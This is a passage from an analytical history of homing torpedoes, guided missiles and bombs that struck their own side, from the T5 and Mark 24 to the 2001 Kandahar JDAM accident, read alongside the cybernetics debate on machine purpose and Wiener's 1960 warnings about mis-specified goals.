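The Mark 24 and Mark 27 both used depth limits to avoid attacking friendly vessels, but in opposite ways. The Mark 24's targets were under water and the friendly ships nearby were on the surface, so its designers gave it a ceiling at a depth of about 40 feet. If the torpedo rose above that, its depth control took over again and brought it back down, which was meant to keep it away from ships' hulls. The Mark 27's targets were surface ships and the friendly vessel was the submarine below, so it had a floor, a depth below which it would not home.

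The American submarine *Sea Owl* made the first attacks with the Mark 27 in November 1944, in the Yellow Sea. R. C. Gillette, writing for the Naval Submarine League, relates that her captain took her down to 150 feet before firing at a small patrol craft, so that the torpedo could not home on her. The torpedo hit, and *Sea Owl* came up to find the patrol craft sinking. Her captain then hit a second patrol craft from the same depth. The torpedo's depth floor could protect *Sea Owl* only if she fired from below it rather than from near the surface.

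On 1 July 1945, *Haddo* attacked a convoy in fog off Inchon, Korea. The fog lifted, and escorts came after her. She dived, but the sea was only 80 feet deep, so she could not use depth for protection as *Sea Owl* had. She released two Mark 27s, and in Gillette's account the crew hoped the torpedoes would not turn back on her. One sank an escort, and the other escort stopped to pick up survivors. The gamble was reasonable, since *Haddo* was already in serious danger.

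A U-boat on the surface was safe from a Mark 24 because the torpedo's depth ceiling applied to all surface vessels, friendly or enemy. A friendly submarine that had dived was below the ceiling, and nothing in the torpedo protected it. The ceiling did not always protect surface ships either. Milford reports that a Mark 24 chased the British escort carrier *Biter*, which gave rise to the line "BITER bitten by FIDO". This may have happened because the ceiling overrode the vertical steering but left the hydrophones in control of the horizontal steering, so the torpedo could follow a ship from below but not climb to it.

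### Orders to the crews

The remaining safeguards were instructions to people. Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes while working with surface ships against a submarine. The torpedo could not hit the aircraft that dropped it, so the rule was meant to protect friendly ships. It kept them away from the weapon altogether, but it left the aircraft without its best weapon whenever ships had joined the hunt.

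The rule depended on knowing what was in the area, but aircrews did not always know what they were attacking. NavWeaps' *22.4" (56.9 cm) Mark 13*, a data page on American torpedoes, quotes Milford's count of 264 attacks with the Mark 24, of which 204 were against submarines and sank 37. Presumably most of the other 60 were against false contacts, such as whales or wreckage, where a person had chosen to release a torpedo that could not correct the mistake.

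On the German side, Order No. 63 forbade crews to fire at a submarine unless they had definitely identified it as an enemy. The rule was sensible for choosing a target, but it had little bearing on a T5 that had lost its target, because the torpedo kept no record of what its crew had aimed at. It could home on another U-boat within range, perhaps one attacking the same convoy, if that boat became the loudest source in the water, even though no one had fired at it.

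The best-known German instruction was to dive to 60 metres and keep completely silent after firing. Diving was probably the more dependable precaution. A T5 steered left and right but held a constant depth, which Order No. 63 set at 4, presumably metres. Its magnetic exploder could detonate it a few metres beneath a ship, but not more than 40 metres above a submarine. A torpedo following a submarine that had dived to 60 metres would therefore pass harmlessly overhead. Depth also makes a submarine quieter, because higher water pressure suppresses the bubbles around its propellers.

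A U-boat's crew most needed to keep silent while diving, when the boat was still within the torpedo's reach. If a T5 turned round as soon as its straight run ended, a U-boat that stayed near its firing point had nearly a minute and a half to get below it. The straight run took about 32 seconds, a half-circle at the measured turning speed of 22 knots took another 20, and the return took about 35 more.

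The order still left some boats exposed. A U-boat in water shallower than 60 metres could not follow it in full, and one that stayed on the surface to keep up with a convoy had to break it. A neighbouring boat whose crew did not know that a T5 was running had no reason to dive. A captain who obeyed also gave up the chance to watch the result or fire again.

According to the usual account, U-boat headquarters issued this order because of U-972's loss and U-862's escape. The dates and circumstances make that doubtful, at least for U-972. In November 1943, Order No. 63 had already told officers of the watch to crash-dive after firing if the captain was not on the bridge. It specifies no depth and gives no reason, and a quick dive also helps a boat escape an escort, but diving after a shot was already a habit before U-972 fell silent. Headquarters also could not have known what sank a boat that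 never reported and left no survivors. U-862's crew are a more likely influence because they could report what had happened.

### Whether the safeguards corrected the objective

If U-862's torpedo did home on her, better hydrophones would not have helped, because they would have measured her noise correctly. Under the counterfactual test, that makes the attack a specification error. A tighter criterion may not have been available in 1944, since a loud U-boat and an escort could produce the same difference in sound between the left and right hydrophones. The designers would then have had to measure something else or keep the torpedo away from the U-boat.

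The straight run added a measurement of the distance the torpedo had travelled, but that distance did not help identify the object ahead. After 400 metres, the torpedo still steered towards the louder side. The order to dive and the Allied rule about surface ships changed nothing in the torpedo. They kept friendly vessels out of its way, much as air forces bar their own aircraft from a missile battery's airspace.

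Depth limits are a harder case, because there is a good argument that they did improve the objective. A torpedo that steers up and down ends up near the depth of whatever it is following, so its own depth approximates the target's. In a hunt where every submarine was German and every Allied vessel was on the surface, "a noise more than 40 feet down" described an enemy much better than "a noise". It covered fewer Allied vessels and excluded only surfaced U-boats, which aircraft could attack in other ways.

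The Mark 24's depth limit was useful only when friendly vessels were on the surface and the enemy was submerged. When the Navy turned the Mark 24 into the Mark 27, which submarines fired at surface ships, it kept the homing system but reversed the depth limit to protect the submarine that fired it. The designers had to know in advance where friendly and enemy vessels would be, because a limit set for the wrong situation would protect the enemy.

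That does not make these measures a failure. The users needed a torpedo that spared their own side in the situations where they fired it, and a simple rule in a well-controlled area can meet that standard. The record is consistent with the measures working nearly all the time. But except for the depth limits, they restricted where the objective applied without changing it, and the depth limits were an exception only while friends and enemies kept to different depths.

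Other designers did change what counted as a target. During the war, American engineers had also begun developing active torpedoes, which steered by the echoes of their own sound pulses. The new problem was that the seabed, the surface and the water itself also returned echoes. In the Naval Submarine League's *U.S. Navy's First Active Acoustic Homing Torpedoes*, Pelick describes a filter that one group used. It measured the Doppler shift, the change in pitch that motion causes, and picked out echoes whose shift corresponded to more than 1.2 knots. This greatly reduced false alarms but made the torpedo miss very slow submarines. The filter could distinguish a moving submarine from the sea, but a friendly submarine under way would have passed the test as easily as an enemy one.

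## The homing torpedo as a model of purpose, 1943 to 1960

In January 1943, four months before Allied aircraft began dropping the Mark 24, a philosophy journal published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short paper that used a homing torpedo to explain what a purpose is. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to defend teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve. Many scientists distrusted it because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. The three men thought that a machine steering itself towards a target showed how to keep purpose without backward causation.

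In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the idea to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's unsuccessful attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Wiener later gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and the 1943 paper became one of its founding texts.

### The 1943 definition

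Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object only through its inputs and outputs. They define behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies its own energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as a torpedo does when it hits a ship.

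"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) argues that only some machines are purposeful. A clock is built for a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. People use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random. According to the paper, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is "intrinsically purposeful" because reaching the goal is part of how it works.

The homing torpedo works by negative feedback. The machine's distance from its goal, or its error in pointing at the goal, controls what it does next, so that each correction reduces the error. The T5 did this with two hydrophones and a rudder. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under this kind of control. A frog striking at a fly is purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too quick for any signal from the fly to change it. The straight-running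 torpedoes that *Tang* fired were not teleological either, because their gyroscopes corrected their heading without any signal from the enemy ship.

A further distinction is between machines and animals that predict a target's movement and those that only follow it. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. The T5 was closer to the amoeba, since it turned towards the source of the noise and did not estimate where the ship was heading.

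Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that overshoots its target gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and may swing wider each time until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they lift a glass to their mouths. The comparison led them to propose that the cerebellum's main job is to control such feedback. In both examples the failure is missing the goal, and they do not consider a machine that steers perfectly to the wrong target.

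### Has a torpedo that sinks its own submarine achieved its purpose?

If a T5 turned round after its straight run, followed the propellers of the U-boat that fired it, and sank the boat, the torpedo would have achieved its purpose under the 1943 definition. It would have supplied its own energy, corrected its course by negative feedback, and made contact with the loudest propeller in range. An observer who recorded only the inputs and outputs would find nothing wrong with the run.

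The definition leaves some room for a different answer, because it depends on how an observer may interpret the behaviour. An observer who had watched a hundred T5s hit a hundred escorts might well decide that the goal was escorts, but "the loudest propeller" would fit those runs just as well. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only when something other than the escort is louder, as in the American trials where captured T5s weaved about behind a pair of clattering steel bars. After a trial like that, it is no longer believable that the torpedo steers for escorts.

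A little algebra shows why better feedback would not have helped. Let $h$ be the torpedo's heading, $\theta_s$ the direction of the loudest sound and $\theta_e$ the direction of the ship the crew wants to hit. The crew's error is

$$\theta_e - h = (\theta_s - h) + (\theta_e - \theta_s).$$

The rudder drives the first term towards zero but has no effect on the second. The second term is zero if the escort is the loudest thing in the water, but may be 180 degrees if the U-boat is. In that case, a more accurate T5 would only have hit the U-boat more reliably.

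The word "purpose" covers three things here, and the clock, the gun and the torpedo illustrate one each. The *machine's goal* is the condition that its feedback tends to bring about, which for the T5 was contact with the loudest propeller. The *designer's purpose* is what the engineers built the weapon to do, which was to sink escorts without endangering the U-boat. The *user's purpose* is what the crew wants from a particular shot. In the earlier notation for target criteria, the user's purpose determines the set $T$ of intended targets, while the machine's goal depends on the set $C$ of measurements that trigger an attack.

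When U-862 fired a T5 in 1944, the designers' intended target, the captain's target and the torpedo's actual target may all have been different. The designers meant the T5 mainly for escorts, the captain fired it at a tanker, and the torpedo, if it was homing when it came back, was steering for U-862. In the American trials, the Navy fired German torpedoes at its own ships to find out whether noisemakers worked. The designers had not intended that use, but the torpedoes still steered by the same rule.

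A T5 that sinks its own U-boat therefore achieves the machine's goal but defeats the purposes of the people who built and fired it. In terms of goals, that mismatch is a specification error. *Tang*'s last torpedo was a different case, since it failed even to hold the course its gyroscope was supposed to keep.

### Taylor's clock

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the definition in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science, the journal that had published the original paper. The same issue carried a reply and a rejoinder.

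Rosenblueth and colleagues never define "correlation", so Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, takes it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. But almost any process ends with its object standing in some relation to something else. According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a dissertation on the history of teleology, Taylor concluded that a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January would count as purposeful, because it has reached a final condition correlated with an event. So would a weighted roulette wheel. The 1943 paper had used clocks and roulette wheels as its standard examples of machines without purposes, so its definition, read this way, contradicted its own examples.

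Taylor suspected that nobody can say which final state of a lifeless process is its goal without tacitly relying on what some person wanted. This would apply even to the reply that stopping at midnight was obviously not the clock's goal.

He also thought the definition too narrow, because a goal need not be an object in the surroundings. Nahas quotes an example that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry gave in 1918, of a person hunting for a pin when there is no pin to find. The hunt has a purpose, even though no signal can come from a pin that doesn't exist.

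In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some irritation that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their paper. Their main answer was a principle of method, that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act" (as quoted by Nahas) and not from speculation about what sort of thing is acting. They also widened their claim, now accepting that passive objects, such as a compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel, could behave purposefully.

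The compass shows the problem with that concession. A needle on the bridge of a steel ship lines up with the combined magnetism of the earth and the hull, so it points a little away from north. Judged by its behavior alone, the needle is doing what it always does, and the navigator calls the result an error because the navigator wanted north.

In his rejoinder, Taylor gave the account of purpose that his first paper had lacked. He proposed that a purpose requires a desire for some result and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. The belief can be tacit, as when someone sits down without thinking about whether the chair will hold. A torpedo presumably has neither beliefs nor desires, so on this view only the people involved have purposes. Since the torpedo has no goal, a T5 that sinks its own U-boat has not attained the wrong one.

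Taylor was right about the definition, but the torpedo still has a much better claim to purpose than the clock does. The torpedo turns when the ship turns, whereas the clock would have stopped at the same moment even if New Year had come an hour later. Later philosophers built this difference into their accounts. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes the two usual tests, both of which the broken clock fails: a system is plastic if it can reach the same state from different starting points, and persistent if it corrects itself after a disturbance.

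Bedau does not think this is enough. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom however often and from whichever side it is pushed, yet nobody thinks it is trying to get there. He also objects that a malfunctioning system would count as directed to the wrong goal. If an engineer wired a T5's left and right hydrophones the wrong way round, it would turn away from every propeller it detected, persistently and from any starting point. On the behavioural tests, its goal would be to avoid ships. We would call it broken because we know what it is for, and a record of its movements would not show that. Bedau concludes that the behavioural approach fails because it tries to leave values out.

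### Jonas on serving a purpose

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, criticized the torpedo example on different grounds in 1953. He objected mainly that the definition should not include any machine of this kind, and was less concerned that it included the wrong ones.

1. A thing can serve a purpose that belongs to someone else, as a hammer does, or it can have a purpose of its own.
2. Feedback explains how sensing guides movement. It does not explain why the thing should move towards one object rather than another, or move at all. In an animal, hunger or fear does that.
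3. An animal has hunger and fear because it has needs. It must keep taking in food to go on existing, and it can fail.
4. A feedback machine has no such needs. It exists just as well switched off as running.
5. So the machine only serves the purposes of the people who make and use it.

Nahas summarises the charge as a confusion between serving a purpose and carrying one out, and similarly argues that a borrowed purpose always requires someone to borrow it from. The torpedo is one of the best examples for Jonas's case, because it destroys itself whenever it succeeds.

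The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which seems too strong if it makes an animal's own survival the source of all its purposes. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and then dies. Jonas could reply that the salmon had spent its life until then feeding and escaping predators, which no torpedo does, and that is probably enough to preserve the distinction between animals and torpedoes.

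But a creature with needs of its own can still pursue the wrong thing. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick because it responds to the chick's gape and calls as it would to those of its own young. The bird has intrinsic purpose in Jonas's sense, yet it makes much the same kind of mistake as the T5. Whether a torpedo "really" has a goal therefore matters little in explaining why it hits a friendly vessel.

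The explanation needs both levels of description, the torpedo's behavior and people's intentions. The Allied engineers who designed the towed noisemaker had to know what the torpedo steered for, and Rosenblueth and Wiener's method of studying what a machine does was the right way to answer that question. But to call the loss of a U-boat to its own torpedo a failure, we also have to know what the torpedo's designers and the U-boat's crew wanted, as Taylor and Jonas insisted.

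### Wiener in 1960: the purpose put into the machine

By the end of the 1950s Wiener had moved from asking how to recognise a purpose in a machine to asking how to be sure that the purpose was the right one. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960), a *Science* article based on a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, opens by rejecting the common argument that machines would always remain under human control because nothing could come out of them that their makers had not put in.

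Wiener's first reason for doubting it is speed. People may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but perhaps not until long after it has finished. Their criticism would then be too late to help, like a driver's reaction after the car has hit the wall.

His second reason is learning. IBM had a checkers program that scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. It periodically stopped playing to review its past games and adjust the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but could not have predicted the final weights, whereas the T5's engineers knew its steering rule, which they had built and which stayed the same in the water.

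An operator also needs to know when to stop the machine, as well as having a way to stop it. Wiener argues that human action, too, works by feedback, and that a person who lacks information cannot know when to act. He compares a paralysed patient, who cannot move, with a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but cannot stand up either, for lack of any sense of where the limbs are. O'Kane, on the bridge of *Tang*, was like the paralysed patient, because he could see the torpedo coming round but had no means of stopping it. The operator of the invented harbour gun, who had a stop button but never got the pilot's message, was like the patient with ataxia.

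Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough wars for them to learn from would probably kill everyone. The machines would have to learn from war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under the rules but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

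In each of his other examples, someone gets exactly what they asked for. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. A sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

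Wiener concludes that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they must make certain beforehand that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire". His article does not mention torpedoes, and nothing in it suggests that accidents with them prompted the argument. But a T5 fits his description closely, because the crew that fired it could not recall it.

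The sentence also depends on a distinction that the 1943 definition could not express. That definition recognised only the purpose an observer infers from a machine's behaviour, so there was no second purpose for it to differ from. Wiener now needed to distinguish the purpose put into the machine from the purpose desired. He did not present this as a change of mind, and perhaps it wasn't one, because the 1943 paper had at least mentioned the purposes of clockmakers and gunners before setting them aside.

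His emphasis on speed is less convincing than the rest. The bottle factory takes months to ruin its owner, and anyone could have walked into the warehouse and counted during that time. The outcome depends on whether a correction arrives before the harm is done, and people can miss a slow process as easily as a fast one. He also does not mention a remedy that navies were already using. The T5's designers could not put the desired purpose into the torpedo, because its hydrophones could not tell a U-boat from an escort, so headquarters told the U-boat to dive out of the way.

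In *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface he signed in August 1963, Wiener restates the war-game example in words that come close to describing self-targeting. He writes that a machine programmed for victory will pursue it even at the cost of "the extermination of your own side", unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. He adds that a "goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals" unless we design it to.

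The book also discusses failsafe devices, which were then popular as a protection against accidental nuclear war. Wiener considered them legitimate and useful against a danger that somebody had already understood, but of very little value against one that nobody had recognised. The T5's straight run was a useful precaution because its designers had foreseen that the torpedo might home on the U-boat. They had not foreseen the towed noisemaker, and the torpedo had no protection against it.

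## Guided missiles and bombs that struck their own side, 1972 to 2001

Homing torpedoes follow propeller noise as a stand-in for "enemy", while guided missiles and bombs use other stand-ins. An anti-radiation missile homes on a radar's transmissions, many anti-ship missiles home on the radar echo from a hull, and a satellite-guided bomb flies to a set of map coordinates. American anti-radiation missiles and satellite-guided bombs have struck their own side. A Soviet radar-homing anti-ship missile sank a Soviet warship in 1987, although it may not have been homing when it hit her.

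### Homing on a radar's transmissions

A radar gives itself away by working. It sends out radio pulses and waits for the faint echoes, and a receiver on an aircraft or missile can pick up the pulses directly. Their strength at the receiver is

$$S = \frac{PG}{4\pi r^2},$$

where $P$ is the transmitter's power, $r$ is the distance, and $G$, the gain, measures how strongly the antenna concentrates its power in the receiver's direction. The gain can easily be 1,000 times higher in the main beam than off to the side. A radar pointing straight at a missile is therefore as easy to receive as an identical radar 32 times closer that is pointing elsewhere.

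The seeker first rejects signals outside its frequency band. More advanced seekers also measure how long each pulse lasts, how often the pulses come and how the beam sweeps, since these differ between types of radar. The seeker then compares the signal in several small antennas to find the direction of the source, much as the T5 torpedo compared the sound in its two hydrophones.

The pulses don't show who owns the radar. At best they reveal its type, and even that may not settle the question, because armed forces buy and capture each other's equipment. Iraq, for example, seized American-made Hawk anti-aircraft batteries from Kuwait in 1990.

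The Shrike, which American aircraft first used over North Vietnam in 1965, was a simple missile of this kind. Before take-off, ground crews fitted one of several seekers, each of which covered a limited band of frequencies. The seeker faced straight ahead, so the pilot chose a target largely by pointing the aircraft at it. If the radar shut down during the missile's flight, the Shrike could no longer home in on it.

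### USS *Worden*, April 1972

On 16 April 1972, during heavy air raids on the port of Haiphong, two Shrike missiles from American aircraft struck the guided-missile ship USS *Worden* off the coast of North Vietnam. The usual figures are one man killed and nine wounded. Fragments also disabled much of the ship's electronic equipment.

It is less clear why the missiles steered for the ship. The aircrew may have mistaken her radar for one on shore and aimed at it. Or they may have aimed at a shore radar, and the missiles may have picked up the ship's stronger signal on the way. Both explanations are technically plausible because the radars on American warships and the Fan Song radars that guided North Vietnamese missiles used frequencies near 3 gigahertz.

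Better seekers of the same type would not have saved *Worden*, because the ship really was transmitting, so the attack counts as a specification error under the counterfactual test, whichever explanation is right. A tighter criterion might have saved the ship if the seeker could have recognised the Fan Song's pulse pattern, but that was probably beyond a small missile in 1972. A pilot who knew where the ship was could have fired on another heading or not at all, so the attack may also have been a supervision lapse. *Worden*'s crew could also have switched off the ship's radars, but only if someone had warned them during the missiles' short flight.

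### The B-52 and the HARM, 1991

The High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) succeeded the Shrike and covered a much wider range of frequencies. In 1991 a HARM apparently blew most of the tail off an American B-52 bomber over Iraq. The fullest account is *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel's Anti-Radiation Missile Blew Apart...*, an article on the defence news site The War Zone.

The bomber was one of a pair flying into Iraq at night, about 200 feet above the desert. F-4G Wild Weasels, which specialised in attacking air-defence radars, were flying high above them. The bombers had their own radars in the tail, one to aim the tail guns at pursuing fighters and another to detect approaching missiles.

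An F-4G crew detected what they thought was the radar of an anti-aircraft gun battery in the bombers' path and fired a HARM. The missile exploded just behind one of the B-52s, tearing off nearly everything behind the vertical fin and destroying both tail radars. The bomber came within feet of the ground before its crew regained control and landed at Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. The aircraft was repaired and returned to service.

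The story is probably true in outline, but little physical evidence supports it. According to We Are The Mighty's *Why the B-52 Bomber no longer activates its tail guns*, the only definite conclusion ground crews could draw from inspecting the damage was that ground fire was highly unlikely. The only precise date, the first night of the war, comes from a personal blog post, Bent Corner's *The night an F-4G Wild Weasel fired a missile at a B-52G* (2007).

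Accounts also differ on whether the missile homed on the gun radar or the missile-warning radar, and on what the F-4G crew fired at. According to The War Zone, the crew more likely fired at a real Iraqi battery, while Bent Corner says they fired at the bomber's own radar by mistake.

The War Zone persuasively explains how either mistake was possible. American aircraft identified radars by comparing their signals with a library of known radars. Many anti-aircraft gun radars had very similar signals, so the library grouped them under one general label, "AAA", for anti-aircraft artillery. The signals from the B-52's tail radars were similar enough to get that label too. The F-4G crew apparently fired without identifying the radar more specifically.

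In the notation for target criteria, write $m(x)$ for the detailed measurement of a signal and $\ell(m(x))$ for the label that the library attaches to it. For the friendly radar $f$ and the enemy radar $e$,

$$\ell(m(f)) = \ell(m(e)) = \text{AAA}.$$

This condition is weaker than $m(f) = m(e)$, which would make it impossible for any criterion to separate friend from enemy. If the detailed measurements differed slightly, that difference was lost when both received the same label, and a finer label could have spared the bomber. "Very similar" suggests that the measurements did differ, but perhaps by too little to detect reliably in combat.

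If the F-4G crew fired at a real battery, this was a specification error, because even a perfect seeker would have picked up the bomber's tail radar, which also met the criterion. A finer label might have prevented it. A rule about movement might have too, since a gun battery stays still while a bomber covers a mile about every ten seconds. But a passive seeker measures direction, not distance, so it would have had trouble telling the two apart quickly. The crew were escorting the B-52s and knew roughly where they were, but they probably didn't know that the tail radars carried the same label as the guns. If they had known, they could have waited until the bombers were clear of the missile's path.

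If the crew fired at the bomber itself, more of the error was theirs, because a person rather than the seeker chose the wrong radar. But that radar was already labelled "AAA" in the library, so a finer label could have prevented this error too. It is hard to hold the crew wholly responsible when they relied on the instrument they had been given for this decision.

The Air Force had removed the tail guns from all its B-52s by 1992. The War Zone attributes this to cost and changed tactics, while We Are The Mighty also mentions the risk of friendly fire. The Air Force kept the missile-warning radar. If that radar was the HARM's target, removing the guns did not fix the cause, and changing one type of aircraft could not protect other friendly radars. In 2003 an American jet fired a HARM at a friendly Patriot missile battery.

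### Homing on an echo

Anti-ship missiles that home on a radar echo usually carry a small radar in the nose, so they can attack a ship that is not transmitting. The missile flies on autopilot to the area where the target should be. Its seeker then switches on, sweeps the sector ahead, ignores echoes that are too weak or outside a set range of distances, and locks on to one of the rest. Depending on the design, that may be the first suitable echo, the strongest, or the one closest to the target's expected position.

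The pulse weakens on the way out and the echo weakens on the way back, so the received power follows

$$P_r \propto \frac{\sigma}{r^4},$$

where $\sigma$, the radar cross-section, measures how strongly the object reflects. Halving the distance makes the echo 16 times stronger. In an invented example, a seeker receives echoes from an old hulk 12 kilometres ahead and a freighter 8 kilometres ahead. The distances alone favour the freighter by $(12/8)^4$, or about five times. A seeker that locks on to the strongest echo will therefore pick the freighter even if it reflects only a quarter as well as the hulk.

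In a similar incident near Hawaii in December 1988, the weapon hit a neutral ship rather than its own side. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that an F/A-18 from the carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon missile with no warhead at a target hulk, but its guidance system locked on to the *Jag Vivek*, a 250-foot Indian merchant ship. The missile still killed a 36-year-old crewman. Although this was not self-targeting, it shows the mechanism as clearly as any other case. The freighter had reportedly entered restricted waters on a missile range about 80 miles from Kauai.

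The criterion amounted to "a ship in this part of the range", which picked out the hulk as long as no other ship was there. The seeker measured the *Jag Vivek* correctly, so the cause was a specification error. Searching a smaller area around the hulk might have prevented the strike, depending on how close the freighter was. An operator who knew about the freighter could have waited. A fuller report in the Los Angeles Times (1988) gives the Harpoon's speed as 684 miles per hour and its nominal range as 65 miles, so its longest flight takes just under six minutes. A freighter at 12 knots covers little more than a nautical mile in that time. The *Jag Vivek* must therefore have been near the hulk, or near the missile's path to it, when the pilot fired, and a thorough search of the range at that moment should have found the ship.

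### The *Musson*, April 1987

On 16 April 1987 the *Musson*, a small missile ship of the Soviet Pacific Fleet, was practising anti-aircraft fire in the Sea of Japan with its sister ship *Vikhr* and an anti-submarine ship. Missile boats launched two RM-15M missiles, practice versions of the Termit anti-ship missile, towards the group as targets.

Naval Today's *Russia* (2012), a short report from Russian navy sources on a memorial ceremony, describes the accident. A missile boat 21 kilometres away fired the target. *Musson* launched two anti-aircraft missiles at it and fired her gun several times, but the target struck her port side and wrecked the control rooms, killing the captain and other officers. The target still held a great deal of fuel and oxidiser, which spread over the ship and ignited. The crew fought the fire for about six hours before it reached the magazines. Of those aboard,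 39 died and rescuers saved 37.

The combat version of the Termit could home on a ship's radar echo. If this missile had a working seeker, *Musson* would have given it a large, suitable echo almost straight ahead. But Naval Today reports a different view, that the missile was damaged, went out of control and turned towards the ship. Presumably *Musson*'s own fire did the damage, although Naval Today doesn't state this explicitly. On that view, wreckage hit the ship by chance.

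The result of the counterfactual test depends on which explanation is correct. If the missile was homing, its seeker detected a real ship and its criterion failed to exclude that ship, which is a specification error. In that case, keeping the seeker off for the whole flight would have prevented the attack, and the missile could still have served as a target for the gunners. If the missile was out of control, the cause was a control fault, as with *Tang*'s torpedo, and neither better sensors nor a better criterion would have helped. In either case, a watchful operator had little time to act, since a missile flying at about 300 metres per second covers 21 kilometres in 70 seconds.

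A later exercise by the same fleet helps show how plausible the second explanation is, since wreckage could evidently land very close to a ship without any homing. *Binoculars from the commander-in-chief*, an article on the Russian military website Military Review, describes how seven targets were fired at a group of four ships led by the *Admiral Tributs* on 27 October 1989. The planners set the courses of several of the missiles to pass 2 kilometres astern of her, but one that the ships had shot down fell three or four cables (about 550 to 750 metres) from her side. A burning target drone came down one or two cables ahead, and she had to turn to avoid it. The officers on her bridge ducked below the windows.

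The planners took homing seriously too. They restricted the seekers of the two air-launched missiles to 16 degrees either side of their course and set a flight-time limit of 379 seconds. These measures look better suited to protecting bystanders than the ships doing the shooting. A ship 2 kilometres to one side of the missile's path stays inside a 16-degree sector until the missile is about

$$\frac{2}{\tan 16^\circ} \approx 7 \text{ kilometres}$$

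away. If the time limit was a cut-off, it came too late to protect the group, because at 303 metres per second the missiles would have flown about 115 kilometres, and their launch points were only 65 and 70 kilometres from the ships. If it was instead the earliest moment at which homing could begin, the missiles would already have passed, which would have been a much better safeguard. The article's wording fits both readings, and it does not connect the precautions with *Musson*.

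The missile that hit *Musson* may well have locked onto the wrong echo, but this evidence does not prove it. The *Jag Vivek* is a proven example of that error.

### Kandahar, 5 December 2001

The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that uses satellite navigation to steer it to a set of coordinates. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* gives its expected accuracy as 13 metres and its success rate as 95 per cent.

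A JDAM senses nothing about what is at its target coordinates. Here $m(x)$ is the position of an object, and $C$ is a small area around a point $c$. The engineers who built the Shrike and the Harpoon wrote much of the target criterion in advance, whereas the people who request and drop a JDAM write a new one each time by supplying $c$ before the drop.

On 5 December 2001, American Special Forces and Afghan allies were fighting the Taliban north of Kandahar when a 2,000-pound JDAM from a B-52 struck their own position. *Defense Department Report, December 5*, an account of that day's Pentagon briefing, lists three American soldiers and five Afghan fighters killed and 19 Americans wounded. The Christian Science Monitor reported six Afghans killed and about 40 people injured. The higher injury count may include Afghan wounded whom the Pentagon had not yet counted. Hamid Karzai, who was about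 to become Afghanistan's interim leader, was with the group and survived.

PBS (2001) reported the same day that a similar bomb had wounded five American soldiers in an earlier accident, during the prison uprising near Mazar-e-Sharif in late November.

The cause remained unsettled for months. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2001), written three weeks afterwards, lists four possibilities: someone had entered the wrong coordinates, the fins had jammed, a deep valley had blocked the satellite signal, or someone had miscalculated the target's height. Jammed fins would have been a control fault and a lost satellite signal a sensor error, but either could have left the same crater.

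An unnamed senior defence official gave the present explanation in March 2002. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) gives the most detailed sequence of events. An Air Force combat controller, who directed aircraft from the ground, was using a hand-held satellite navigation receiver that soldiers called a "plugger". He worked out the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy F-18s, then in decimal degrees for the B-52. The battery was low, so he replaced it. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own position, as its makers had programmed it to do. The controller did not realise this and sent the bomber his own coordinates.

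The battery explanation fits the main facts, except for one detail. The Pentagon briefing placed the explosion about 100 metres from the troops, which is a large miss for a bomb accurate to 13 metres. *friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002), which quotes a press report of the official's account, places the impact on a battalion command post. The first figure may have been a hurried estimate, or the controller may have been standing some distance from most of the troops. The battery explanation is still by far the best available, though it relies on one official's word.

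If this account is right, no sensor failed. The receiver measured its position correctly, and the bomb flew to the point it had been given. A tighter criterion, such as a ban on targets within a set distance of the sender, would have prevented the attack. So would a controller who knew what the receiver displayed after a restart, or a bomber crew who knew exactly where the soldiers were. The attack was therefore both a specification error and a supervision lapse. It was the same sort of mistake as setting an alarm clock to "p.m." instead of "a.m.", which Scharre mentions as an everyday example of automation's brittleness.

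### The default, the interface and the user

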